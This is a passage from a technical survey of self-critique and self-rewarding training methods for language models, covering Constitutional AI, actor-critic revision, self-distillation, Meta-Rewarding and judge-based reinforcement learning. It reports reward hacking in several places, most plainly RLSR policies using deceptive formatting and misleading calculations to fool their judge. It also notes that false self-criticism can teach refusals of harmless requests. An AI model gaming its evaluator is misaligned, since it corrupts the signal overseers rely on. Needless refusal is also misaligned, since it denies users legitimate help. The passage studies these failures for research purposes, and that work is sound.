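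They had first tested whether language models could make such choices, using 438 pairs of answers they had already ranked. Larger models did better, and reasoning before choosing helped the larger ones considerably. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters, the largest size they used, would compete with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Only some of the roles shared weights:

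| Role | Weights |
|---|---|
| Answering, criticising and revising in the first stage | The helpful model, for all three |
| Learning from the revisions | A pretrained model |
| Writing pairs of answers in the second stage | The model from the first stage |
| Choosing between them | A pretrained model, or the helpful model if it reasons first |
| Supplying the reward | A separate preference model |
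| Learning from the reward | The model from the first stage |

Constitutional AI therefore used a single model only in the revision stage. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* later used the model being trained as the judge too.

Crowdworkers found the final model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. Raters in this test had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured the new method because the people who labelled the older models' training data had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The mismatch also shows a practical advantage of the method, since Bai and colleagues could change the standard by rewriting a few sentences instead of collecting new labels.

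### A critic that predicts what will happen

A reader can often see that an answer is harmful from the text alone. An agent's action is harder to judge, because its effects may appear only many steps later. Natural Language Actor-Critic, which Hong and colleagues first posted in December 2025, trains the critic to predict those effects. ("Actor" is the usual name in reinforcement learning for the policy.)

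One of their examples comes from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers under a set of company rules. A customer wants to make several exchanges, but the rules allow the agent to modify an order only once. The same model takes four roles in turn:

- **Policy.** It reads the conversation so far, $s_t$, and writes a short thought and an action, $a_t$. In the example it changes the first item immediately.
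- **Predictor.** It reads $s_t$ and $a_t$ and writes a forecast, $d_t$. The first change will succeed, but the next one will fail because the order can no longer be modified.
- **Evaluator.** It reads one or more forecasts and writes a critique. The action was not the best one, because it ignored the customer's later requests.
- **Improver.** It reads the action and the critique and writes a new action, $a_t^r$. The agent now asks whether the customer wants to change anything else before it modifies the order.

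The policy then trains on the loss $-\log \pi(a_t^r \mid s_t)$, with neither the original action nor the critique in its prompt. In the experiments, one forecast per action was enough, and the model wrote the forecast and critique together.

The forecasts are only useful if they are accurate, so the predictor needs training as well. An ordinary critic predicts a number, the total reward still to come. It can learn from a single step, because the Bellman equation relates the value of an action to the reward it brings and the value of what follows:

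$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. Hong and colleagues' "language Bellman backup" does the same with text. After the agent acts, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, such as a database reply. The model forecasts the rest of the task from this new situation. Another prompt then has it combine the real observation with the forecast into one description, with more emphasis on what happened immediately. That description becomes the target for the predictor, which must learn to write it from $s_t$ and $a_t$ alone:

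$$\mathcal{L}_1 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{B}M_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t) \,\|\, M_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)\big)$$

$M_\theta$ is the model acting as predictor, and $\mathcal{B}M_{\bar\theta}$ is the distribution of target descriptions. The predictor and the policy thus both learn from text that the model wrote using information it will not have later.

The model generates the targets using weights $\bar\theta$, a moving average of the trained weights. Each update mixes in 0.5% of the new weights, so the weights in the average have a mean age of 199 updates. Hong and colleagues use the average to prevent collapse, in which a model trained on its own text gradually loses variety.

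It did not prevent another kind of collapse, in which the agent's score eventually fell to zero in every run. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the prompts for combining forecasts and revising actions, which the model isn't directly trained on. As training changes the shared weights, the model gets worse at following them. A separate improver with frozen weights wouldn't have this problem. Hong and colleagues stopped each run before the collapse became noticeable. They also tried penalizing the model for departing from the original model's responses to those two prompts, which prevented the collapse but didn't improve the final score much.

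### How the environment grounds the critic

In τ-bench, the agent gets a reward of 1 only if the final database entries are correct and it has broken no rule. The predictor's target includes both this reward and the real observations, so predicting success when the agent fails counts as an error.

The policy trains on the revised action before anyone has tried it in the environment, so it may learn a revision that is worse than the original. The critic gets evidence of the mistake only when the policy later takes that action and fails. Hong and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best possible policy, but the proof assumes that a revision is never worse than the action it replaces. They accept that this is a strong assumption.

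To measure how much the critic had learned, the researchers had another language model turn each critique into a probability of success. They then calculated how much of the variation in real outcomes these probabilities explained, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always predicting the average scores 0. On 100 unseen attempts at retail tasks, the critic scored 0.18 before training and 0.33 after it. An ordinary critic that predicts a number scored 0.41 after training on the same data. On airline tasks, which were not in the training data, the written critiques scored 0.14 before training and 0.26 after it, and the numerical critic scored 0.28. The numerical critic predicted outcomes better, but a number doesn't tell an improver what to change.

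The table shows results for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Hard mathematics (%) | 20 Questions (% won) | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 73.4 | 24.0 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 25.6 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Self-distillation from four raw attempts | 70.1 | 26.8 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Actor-critic, fresh data only | 72.7 | 32.1 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
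| Actor-critic, half of the data reused | 71.9 | 30.8 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

The method did not improve on PPO in mathematics, where the agent's only action is its answer. The predictor then has no later events to forecast, and the method reduces to ordinary self-refinement. On retail tasks with QwQ-32B, the method led PPO by 0.04, or about 8%, which isn't much more than chance could produce in a single run of 500 scenarios. The results with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B are stronger evidence, since the method scored 0.42 on retail against 0.31 for PPO and 0.32 for GRPO. Hong and colleagues' headline figure of a 30% improvement on retail tasks fits the results for Qwen2.5-7B but not those for QwQ-32B.

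The method also needs fewer new attempts at the tasks, because it can learn from any recorded step, while PPO and GRPO normally learn from fresh attempts by the current policy. The version that reused old data for half of each batch needed half as many new attempts and scored about the same. Hong and colleagues claim that the method needs up to nine times fewer attempts on τ-bench. Most early attempts there fail, and they reason that their method can learn from these failures, whereas many reinforcement learning systems discard groups in which nearly all attempts fail. These figures don't include the extra computation the model needs to write forecasts, a critique and a revision for each recorded step, so the saving matters most where attempts are slow or expensive.

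### Putting the feedback in the prompt

The model doesn't have to write out a revision to learn from feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have it reread its own answer with the feedback in the prompt. At each point in the answer, the model then gives new probabilities for the next token. The copy that sees the feedback is the teacher, and the policy trains to match its probabilities without seeing the feedback, $f$:

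$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \mathrm{stopgrad}\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$, and "stopgrad" means the update treats the teacher as fixed. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

In one example, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. The feedback is an instruction to exclude it. When the model rereads its code with that feedback, most tokens keep nearly the same probability, but those that set the end of the range become much less likely. The method therefore puts most of the penalty on the tokens that caused the mistake, whereas GRPO would penalize every token equally. It requires only a second reading of the answer, which is much faster than writing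 a new one.

The feedback came from a program's error messages and failed tests. If another attempt at the same question had succeeded, the teacher's prompt also included that attempt. On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B started at 27.9%. It reached 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with self-distillation, which matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. Fine-tuning on answers that the teacher wrote out in full gave 42.7%, so the token-by-token comparison accounts for much of the gain. Both methods trained on the same 131 problems used for the final score, with half of the tests held back. The comparison between them is therefore fair, but the scores don't measure how well either model would do on new problems.

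Hübotter and colleagues also varied the contents of the teacher's prompt. The policy reached 39.9% after 60 steps with only error messages and test results, 42.6% with only a successful attempt, and 48.3% with both. Adding the original answer to the prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stick to that answer.

The method depends on a model that can make good use of feedback. It barely improved on GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models and did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also needs a stable teacher. When the teacher used the policy's current weights, the best score was 36.1% and training eventually failed. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and a teacher that used a moving average of the policy's weights reached 49.3%.

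Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, give the teacher a worked solution instead of feedback on the attempt. They keep the teacher frozen and reverse the two distributions in the loss:

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

This version penalises the policy most for giving low probability to tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. On a set of competition problems, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 36.7% to 41.1% after 100 steps, while the original direction lowered it to 35.0%.

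With self-distillation, Qwen3-1.7B's average score over three competitions rose from 37.1% to 42.5%, compared with 37.7% at GRPO's best checkpoint. Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 61.8% to 63.4%, slightly below GRPO's best of 64.0%. However, self-distillation used one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. Direct fine-tuning on the same worked solutions lowered the average at all three model sizes tested. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' concise style, which led the models to reason less.

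### When self-distillation harms reasoning

A teacher that sees the solution can write confidently, but the policy doesn't see it and may need to explore and check its work. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the policy learns the teacher's confident style. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong, varied the help in the prompt, and counted uses of ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

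| Help in the prompt | Share correct | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written without help and, separately, on 800 that it had written after reading the full solution. Training on the first set had little effect. Training on the second reduced accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 54.8% to 20.2%, and on MATH500, an easier test, from 92.2% to 65.5%. All the answers in both sets were correct, so checking the final answers would have found nothing wrong with the training data.

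Hübotter and colleagues' method caused similar harm. When the teacher's prompt included full solutions, the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The harm was smaller when the prompt gave the solution without its reasoning. It was greater with a moving-average teacher than with a frozen one, probably because the teacher became more confident as the policy did, and then trained the policy to express even less doubt.

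To test whether the loss of doubt caused the decline, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during ordinary GRPO training. Accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. The penalty also made answers shorter, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from that of reasoning less.

These results seem to contradict the gains Hübotter and colleagues reported on chemistry questions, where answers became more accurate and up to eleven times shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of problems. The chemistry data contain six main types of question, so a model can learn a direct method for each. The mathematics data contain about 14,000 different problems, and the tests use new ones. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly raised its score on those problems. With 512 problems,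 self-distillation did worse than GRPO, and it lowered accuracy on new competition problems at every training set size.

Zhao and colleagues' gains on mathematics are harder to reconcile with this, since their teacher also read full solutions. They may have avoided the problem by limiting how much any one token could contribute to the loss. Without this limit, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's performance collapsed. They had noticed that the teacher and policy differed more on stylistic words than on mathematical ones. They also trained for only 100 steps. But Chen and colleagues report that another paper found the basic method consistently fails on models that reason at length, and that a third traced the failures to a training signal concentrated on style.

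Self-distillation can also make answers less varied. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) analyses the case where the teacher reads one of the model's own successful attempts. Suppose a model uses one correct method four times as often as another. Ideal reinforcement learning would leave that ratio unchanged, because both methods earn the same reward. Self-distillation can increase the ratio, because the teacher's preferences reflect the model's own. In tests on path-finding and science questions, self-distillation achieved competitive average accuracy but produced much less diverse answers than reinforcement learning.

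Hong and colleagues' method may carry a similar risk. When a reasoning model revises an action, its reasoning tends to mention the critique, which the policy won't see. Hong and colleagues therefore prompt the model to rewrite the reasoning as if the revised action had been its first attempt. The policy then learns from reasoning that omits the evidence behind its conclusion. They don't test whether this makes the model overconfident.

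### What a false criticism does

The methods differ in what outside information they need, and in how that information reaches the policy.

| Method | Information from outside the model | What the policy learns to match |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, first stage | Written principles | The text of the revision |
| Hong and colleagues | Rewards and observations from the environment | The text of the revised action |
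| Hübotter and colleagues | Error messages, and tests that identify successful attempts | The teacher's probability for each token |
| Zhao and colleagues | A worked solution to every problem | The teacher's probability for each token |

The written principles are the easiest of these to supply, but they don't establish whether a particular criticism is true. If a model criticises a harmless answer as dangerous, it will probably replace the answer with a refusal, and the policy will learn to refuse. The judge in the second stage follows the same kind of principles and may make the same mistake, which leaves only the human labels for helpfulness to discourage these refusals.

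When the training target is text, one false criticism can turn a correct answer into a wrong target. The share of correct targets equals the accuracy that the same revision would give at inference. Zhang measured how often Llama-3.1-8B repaired wrong answers and damaged correct ones in school mathematics. At those rates, if a model started at 80% accuracy, only 72% of its training targets would be correct.

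When the target is a set of probabilities, the damage from false criticism depends on how far it changes them. Suppose the policy gives the right token a probability of 0.9. If the criticism lowers the teacher's probability to 0.3, the loss pulls the policy towards 0.3. If the teacher's probability only falls to 0.85, the policy hardly changes. A model that can recognise bad feedback is therefore partly protected, which may be one reason the method works better with stronger models.

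The tests in Hübotter and colleagues' method give right answers some protection too. If an answer passes, the teacher's prompt presents that answer as a correct solution, so the teacher has little reason to reject it. But the test result reaches the policy only through the teacher, and a weak model is a less reliable teacher. Hübotter and colleagues therefore also tried mixing two training signals for each token, the self-distillation signal and GRPO's reward relative to the group:

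$$A = \lambda A_{\text{GRPO}} + (1 - \lambda) A_{\text{self-distillation}}$$

The first term favours passing answers over failing ones, even when the teacher uses its prompt poorly. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the mixture clearly beat pure self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest model compared, but did slightly worse on the stronger ones.

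## Training a model on its own scores

A developer can also train a model on its judgments directly, without any criticism or revision. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, defines self-reward as a policy improving from its own feedback "without relying on additional rules or external models". Few of the best-known systems fit that definition completely. Most of them use human rankings, known answers or a different model at some stage. (Some methods do without a judge prompt and reward agreement with the model's own majority answer.)

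### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The method became widely known in January 2024 through *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University. They started from Llama 2 70B, a model trained only to predict text, and took two small sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote and ranked the answers.

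The first set contained 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human answers. The second contained 1,630 examples of judging. Open Assistant has rankings but no written judgments, so Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the first set and had it judge the volunteers' answers. They kept its judgments for training only where the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 on both sets gave the first model, $M_1$. Each later round had five steps:

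1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after reading eight examples.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. If they have the same score, the prompt is dropped.
5. DPO trains the current model on the pairs, which gives the next model.

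The judge prompt contains a five-point rubric. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the question's basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it, and a fifth for expert quality with nothing superfluous. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving the total.

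Suppose the four answers to a prompt have average scores of 4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.0. DPO then trains the model on only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding just the high-scoring answers to the fine-tuning data, but the model improved only when training included the rejected answers too.

$M_1$ produced 3,964 pairs, which trained $M_2$, and $M_2$ produced 6,942 pairs, which trained $M_3$. The table shows how the three models did.

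| | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Judge accuracy (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Factual questions, Natural Questions (%) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Judge accuracy is the share of pairs of human-written answers that the model ranked as people did. Yuan and colleagues give no unit for length, but it is probably characters.

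At the time, a win rate of 20.4% put $M_3$ above Claude 2 and Gemini Pro on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. All these models are now obsolete, but later systems use the same basic loop.

### What the evaluation could not show

The answers more than doubled in length, and judges tend to favour long answers, so GPT-4 may have preferred $M_3$ partly because its answers were longer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. As a check, they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. They too found that the later models had a larger advantage over a model fine-tuned only on the human answers, but people can also favour long answers.

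However, accuracy on school mathematics and factual questions, which have known answers, fell slightly in both rounds of self-training. Yuan and colleagues describe most such scores as roughly unchanged, and suggest that their training prompts had little to do with these skills. The model probably learned to present information it already had in ways the judge scored highly, rather than to solve harder problems.

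The evidence that the judge improved is also weak. A model fine-tuned only on the human answers was 65.1% accurate as a judge, and adding the judging examples raised this to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training then added 3 points. The test had roughly 500 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The test answers were also human-written, so the test couldn't show whether $M_3$ was better at judging its own, much longer answers.

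The main results also don't include a run in which $M_1$ judged both rounds, so it is impossible to tell whether the improved judge contributed to the improved policy. The loop also relied on two outside models. Llama 2-Chat wrote the prompts, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to decide when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety evaluation and call their results preliminary.

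### Judging the judgments

In the original method, DPO trains the model only on answers, so any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds training for the judge. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times.

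To train the judge, they took the answer to each prompt that had the most varied scores, because the judge was least certain about it. The model, acting as meta-judge, read two of its judgments of that answer and chose the one it considered more accurate. It compared the judgments in both orders, and wins in the favored position counted for less. If the judgment shown first won 60% of the time overall, a win in the first position counted as 0.4 and a win in the second as 0.6.

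They then turned these results into a rating for each judgment, using the formula that RLHF uses to fit a reward model to people's choices. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments formed a pair for DPO, and the model trained on these pairs and the usual pairs of answers.

The researchers also changed how they chose the answers, to stop them growing longer. If the best and worst answers to a prompt scored $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$, the preferred answer was the shortest one that scored at least

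$$(1 - \rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}$$

With scores from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho = 0.4$, any answer that scored 4.4 or more could be the preferred one. The rejected answer was the longest of those that scored 4.2 or less.

The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, statistically adjusted for answer length. The comparison method is self-rewarding training with the same rule for choosing short answers.

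| | Self-rewarding (%) | Meta-rewarding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| After fine-tuning on judging examples | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Round 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Round 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Round 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Round 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

Most of the gain came from self-rewarding training. The meta-judge added about 4 points by the end, mostly in the last round. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, meta-rewarding finished ahead by 29.1% to 27.3%, but it had been slightly behind after round 3. The margins of error on that benchmark are about 2 points each way, so the benefit of the meta-judge is less certain than that of self-rewarding training.

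Both methods kept answers at about 2,000 characters, so these gains are better evidence of improvement than Yuan and colleagues' were. In round 4 of self-rewarding training, the researchers also compared a run that ignored length with one that used $\rho = 0.3$. The second run's answers were 12% shorter. Its unadjusted win rate was 4 points lower, although its adjusted rate was 1 point higher. If a 12% difference in length can change the unadjusted win rate that much, longer answers may account for much of the gain in the 2024 experiment, where length rose by 134%.

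A separate reward model, Starling-RM-34B, did not do better as judge, although it has more than four times as many parameters as the policy. After one round, the policy's adjusted win rate was 24.6% with Starling as judge, compared with 27.9% when the policy judged itself. The researchers suspect that Starling favoured long answers.

### How the meta-judge went wrong

The meta-judge had no training in its own task, and one round of training the shared weights biased it heavily towards higher scores. When it compared two judgments with different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time before that round and 98% of the time afterwards, when it was hardly assessing the judgments any more.

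DPO then trained the judge to write the kind of judgment the meta-judge preferred. After two rounds, the average score the judge gave to the same set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgment it read first. When two judgments had equal scores, it chose the first 48% of the time at the start and 88% after one round.

The researchers stopped training the judge after the first two rounds and trained only the policy in rounds 3 and 4. They say these biases prevented the judge from improving further.

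It isn't clear that the judge had become much better even before that. On 170 pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4, the original model's judgments matched the labels 56% of the time, and the final meta-rewarded model's matched 57%. The results were better when each model picked the best and worst of seven answers and GPT-4 was asked whether it agreed. In round 2, agreement was 62% with meta-rewarding and 55% without it, but by round 4 both methods had reached 64%. The meta-judge may have helped mainly by giving the policy better training data in the early rounds.

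### A frozen judge for puzzles and integrals

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested self-judging on problems whose answers a program could check. They later renamed the method RLSR, for reinforcement learning from self reward. The policy was Qwen 2.5 7B. A frozen copy of it judged each answer correct or incorrect without seeing the correct answer, and GRPO used that verdict as the reward. They showed the judge only the final answer, without the reasoning, to make it harder to manipulate.

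One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. Simonds and colleagues tried four judge prompts, from a simple question to a detailed set of instructions. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers with every prompt. Under three of the four, the policy then learned to use deceptive formatting and misleading calculations that led the judge to approve more and more wrong answers, so rewards stayed high while true performance suffered.

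With the most detailed prompt, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers. The policy improved by about 20%, roughly as much as a policy trained with a program that checked every answer.

All four prompts would probably have passed a test before training, because the answers that fooled the judge appeared only after the policy had trained against it. Simonds and colleagues could identify the reliable prompt because a program checked the answers throughout training.

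On a set of simple integrals, the policy improved even though the judge wrongly approved about 10% of answers and wrongly rejected about 10%. The formula for filtering shows why this is plausible. If the model gets 54% of the problems right, as Qwen did once formatting errors were set aside, and the judge approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, 91% of the approved answers are right. But the share of wrong answers that the judge approved rose gradually during training.

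Simonds and colleagues then ran a fuller loop in which the model wrote its own practice problems, solved them and judged the solutions. The problems were about 9,000 variants of integrals from a competition at MIT. The model's score on the competition's 2025 qualifying exam rose to 43%, which they report as a gain of 8%, and then levelled off. They emphasise that this is above GPT-4o's 42%. However, the exam has only 20 problems, so one point is a fifth of a problem, and even a gain of 8 points is less than two problems.

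They think the score levelled off because the judge was frozen, but they didn't test updating it. Another of their experiments suggests that the judge's ability matters too. They used GPT-4o to judge a stronger version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs. That policy's score rose from 50% to 67% and was still rising when they stopped, although GPT-4o was also frozen and scored lower on the exam than the policy. GPT-4o was also much harder to fool, whichever judge prompt they used.

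### Self-judging in large models

Large developers have combined self-judging with other rewards. In 2024, DeepSeek used the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. For Kimi K2 in 2025, Moonshot used programs and tests to reward answers in mathematics, logic and code, and the model's own judgments to reward tasks such as creative writing.

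Kimi K2's critic first learns to judge answers from a mix of public and internal preference data. During reinforcement learning, it compares the policy's answers in pairs and ranks them using three kinds of criteria. Some, such as clarity and relevance, apply to every answer. People write others for particular kinds of prompt. A third group is meant to prevent reward hacking. It forbids opening with praise for the user, and also forbids explaining why the answer is good, because the policy could otherwise win comparisons by praising its own answers.

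Moonshot also keeps training the critic on the policy's latest answers to problems with checkable solutions. It hopes that the critic will keep up with the policy, and that learning from right and wrong answers will also improve the critic's judgments of essays and conversations. This is reasonable, though mathematics problems can't teach a critic what makes a story good. Moonshot doesn't report an experiment that isolates the effect of these updates.

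The rules against reward hacking penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the critic also rewards clear, direct answers. Moonshot acknowledges that the model may therefore sound certain when it should not. This error came from the criteria, so a critic that applied them more accurately would have reinforced it more consistently.

The model in *DeepSeek-V4* grades its own answers on tasks that are hard to check. It writes an assessment against a rubric instead of producing only a number. On other tasks, simple rules or test cases supply the reward. DeepSeek also applies reinforcement learning to the judgments, so the model is trained to judge and to answer at the same time.

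DeepSeek uses this self-scoring while training specialist models for different subjects. The final model then learns from the specialists by distillation, which replaces the last stage of reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek's previous model. The final model therefore inherits the effects of self-judging, although its own verdicts don't serve as rewards at that stage. DeepSeek calls the scoring highly robust and credits the model's reasoning ability, but gives no figures comparing it with a separate reward model. The use of self-scoring in DeepSeek-V4 shows that the method is practical at that scale, but not how much it contributes to the model's quality.

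### Rubrics that change during training

Rubrics make a judge's standard explicit, but a policy can learn to satisfy the rubric without giving better answers. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes two causes. A criterion may have a loophole, or the rubric may not cover a trick the policy has just learned. In either case, an answer can score as well as a much better reference answer. The paper proposes updating the rubric as new tricks appear, much as a developer using RLHF might collect new human labels.

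In *EvoLM* (2026), one model learns to write both the answers and the rubrics. The training alternates between the two. To improve the rubrics, the system builds pairs of a better answer $a^+$ and a worse answer $a^-$ from the policy's outputs. The model writes several candidate rubrics, and a judge uses each one to score both answers. The reward for a rubric is the difference

$$s(a^+) - s(a^-)$$

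so rubrics that separate the two answers clearly become more likely. This avoids the need for human-written rubrics or outside labels. But the reward is only as good as the ordering of each pair. If the supposedly better answer is actually worse, the model learns to write criteria that favour the mistake.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several related systems. EvoRubrics also trains the policy and the rubric writer together, and Rubicon combines human-written and model-written criteria with defences against recurring tricks.

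### Adding a known answer to the reward

In *AudioRSI* (October 2026), Fan, Ren and colleagues combined self-judgment with an external check. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that processes sound as well as text, on multiple-choice questions about recordings. For each question, the policy wrote eight answers with their reasoning. A copy of the model then compared every pair of answers and decided which had the better reasoning.

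The reward for an answer was

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + \mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}] + \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{7}$$

The last term lies between 0 and 1, so if two answers have a valid format, a wrong one can never receive a higher reward than a right one, however highly the critic scores it. The critic can still affect the ranking among right answers or among wrong ones. This limit makes its mistakes less dangerous but doesn't remove them. If all eight answers are wrong, only the critic's scores distinguish them, and the policy may learn to make wrong answers sound better.

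The critic also receives the recording, so it can check the reasoning against something other than the policy's words. One question asked what had prompted a man to start singing. The first answer was the music, because singing usually follows music. The second was that he began after a chopping sound. The critic correctly chose the second, as did three people who judged the pair independently, but this human check covered only four cases.

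Every 200 steps, the policy's current weights replaced the critic's if the policy answered the current batch of training questions at least as accurately as the old critic. A batch had only eight questions, so chance could easily decide the result. The test also measured how well the model answered questions, not how well it judged answers.

Fan and colleagues compared several versions on the 1,000 questions of MMAU test-mini, a test of audio understanding:

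| Source of the judgments | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None, reward for correct answers and format only | 74.6 |
| Frozen judge from another training run | 75.1 |
| Own critic, replaced every 50 steps | 74.6 |
| Own critic, replaced every 100 steps | 75.6 |
| Own critic, replaced every 200 steps | 76.1 |
| Own critic, replaced every 500 steps | 76.0 |
| Own critic, replaced every 1,000 steps | 75.1 |

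The pattern fits the idea that a critic can change too often or too rarely. But the scores differ by at most 1.5 points, or 15 questions, and Fan and colleagues trained each version only once. They also used this test to choose the 200-step interval. Three other tests, which weren't used to choose the interval, give more convincing evidence that self-judging helped. On these, the full method beat the version without a critic by 3.1, 1.4 and 0.4 points.

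Those tests don't show that replacing the critic was necessary, because Fan and colleagues didn't run them with a frozen critic. The frozen judge in the table is also a different model, so the comparison changes more than one thing.

Training also changed how the model wrote. Phrases that mark a deduction appeared in 94% of its reasoning, compared with 63% without the critic. GPT-4o Audio preferred the new reasoning in about three out of four comparisons. Some of this may be a real improvement, since accuracy also rose. But the phrase count measures only wording, and GPT-4o Audio, which was less accurate on the test than either model, may favour explicit explanations.

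### How the designs compare

These systems differ in how the judge gives its verdict, when its weights change and how much information comes from outside.

| System | Verdict | Judge's weights | Training | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Score out of 5 | Updated each round | DPO in rounds | Human rankings, prompts from Llama 2-Chat, Claude 2 for stopping |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Score out of 5 | Updated each round | DPO in rounds | Human rankings, prompts from Llama 2-Chat |
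| Simonds and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | Frozen | Online, GRPO | No labels in the reward; a program to monitor the judge |
| Kimi K2 | Comparison of two answers | Updated during training | Online | Preference data, checkable problems, human-written criteria |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Assessment against a rubric | Same as the policy's | Online, GRPO | A small set of human annotations |
| Fan and colleagues | Comparison of two answers | Replaced every 200 steps if a check passes | Online, GRPO | Known answers |

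Scores from 1 to 5 are convenient, but they distinguish poorly between answers once most earn nearly full marks. "Meta-Rewarding Language Models" reports that ties were common and that improvements became hard to detect as scores approached 5. High scores also leave less contrast between the preferred and rejected answers. Comparing answers directly avoids the limit of a maximum score. For tasks with one right answer, a verdict of correct or incorrect can be enough, as it was in the Countdown runs with the most detailed prompt.

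The results don't support a general rule for or against freezing the judge. Simonds and colleagues' frozen judge may have limited their policy, and freezing it didn't prevent three of their four prompts from failing. A frozen judge also gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. In Meta-Rewarding, the judge changed and its scores became inflated because the only check on it was another role of the same model. Kimi K2 and AudioRSI use known answers to guide or limit changes to the judge, which seems safer, though neither has a clean comparison to confirm it.

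Training in rounds makes the data easier to inspect. With DPO, the developer generates and judges a whole set of answers before changing any weights, and can remove bad pairs or correct for length, as the Meta-Rewarding paper does. This also takes less compute than running a judge throughout reinforcement learning, as Yuan and colleagues point out. In online training, the policy writes new answers after every update and the judge scores them immediately. The policy gets feedback on its current mistakes, but it can also learn to exploit a weakness in the judge within a single run.

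## How errors and biases grow over repeated rounds

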